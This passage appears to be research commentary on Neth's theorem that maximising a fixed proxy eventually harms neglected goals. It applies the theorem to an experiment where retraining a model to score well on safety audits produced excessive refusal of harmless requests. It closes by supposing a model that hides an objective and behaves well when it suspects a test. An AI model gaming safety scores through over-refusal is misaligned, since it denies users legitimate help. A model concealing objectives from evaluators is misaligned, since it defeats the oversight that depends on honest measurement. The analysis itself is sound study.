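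In Neth's example, the features are happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. Their total value is *x* + *y*, and the resource limit is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

The best possible state has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose people can measure only happiness, so they maximise it. Happiness rises to about 4.25 and beauty falls to 0, so the total is about 4.25. Maximising the proxy is therefore worse than doing nothing if the world began with both features at 3, for a total of 6, but better if it began with both at 2, for a total of 4.

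Neth uses two conditions to separate these cases. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in the best possible states, at least one feature that the proxy leaves out is above its lowest value. In that case, maximising the proxy can't produce the best result. *Actual Balance* holds if some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its lowest value now, and every possible state with that feature at its lowest value is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. The example always satisfies Minimal Balance, but it satisfies Actual Balance only when the starting point is good enough, as it is at 3 and 3.

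Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a different condition, which requires that things can get worse without limit. Neth objects that optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition also guarantees harm only when a neglected feature can fall far enough, and in the example beauty can't fall below zero.

In a similarly structured experiment by Chen and colleagues, twelve agents spent a week retraining a larger model, GLM-4-32B, to improve its scores on Petri audits for ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring version got 48, while the best version the researchers accepted got 21.6. They rejected the first because it refused too many harmless requests, which was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. The ten safety scores don't measure willingness to help, and the agents found that giving it up was the easiest way to raise them. A chatbot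 that refused everything would be worse than the original, at least for most of its users, so Actual Balance is plausible here.

The theorem applies in the long run to features that compete for resources. Moderate optimisation can improve both the proxy and the goal, which fits the agents' safer audits. A neglected feature may also need no resources, in which case optimising the proxy creates no pressure to reduce it. Neth therefore concludes only that people shouldn't maximise a fixed proxy indefinitely, not that they should never use proxies.

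He considers two practical remedies. The first is to optimise several proxies together, as the geometric mean requires, but a set of proxies can still miss a feature that nobody can measure. The second is to stop as soon as things start to get worse, but people have to notice that they are. Developers can notice over-refusal because they can count refused requests after every training run. But if a model had a hidden objective and behaved well whenever it suspected a test, further training might strengthen the objective while every measured score improved, and the developers would have no reason to stop.
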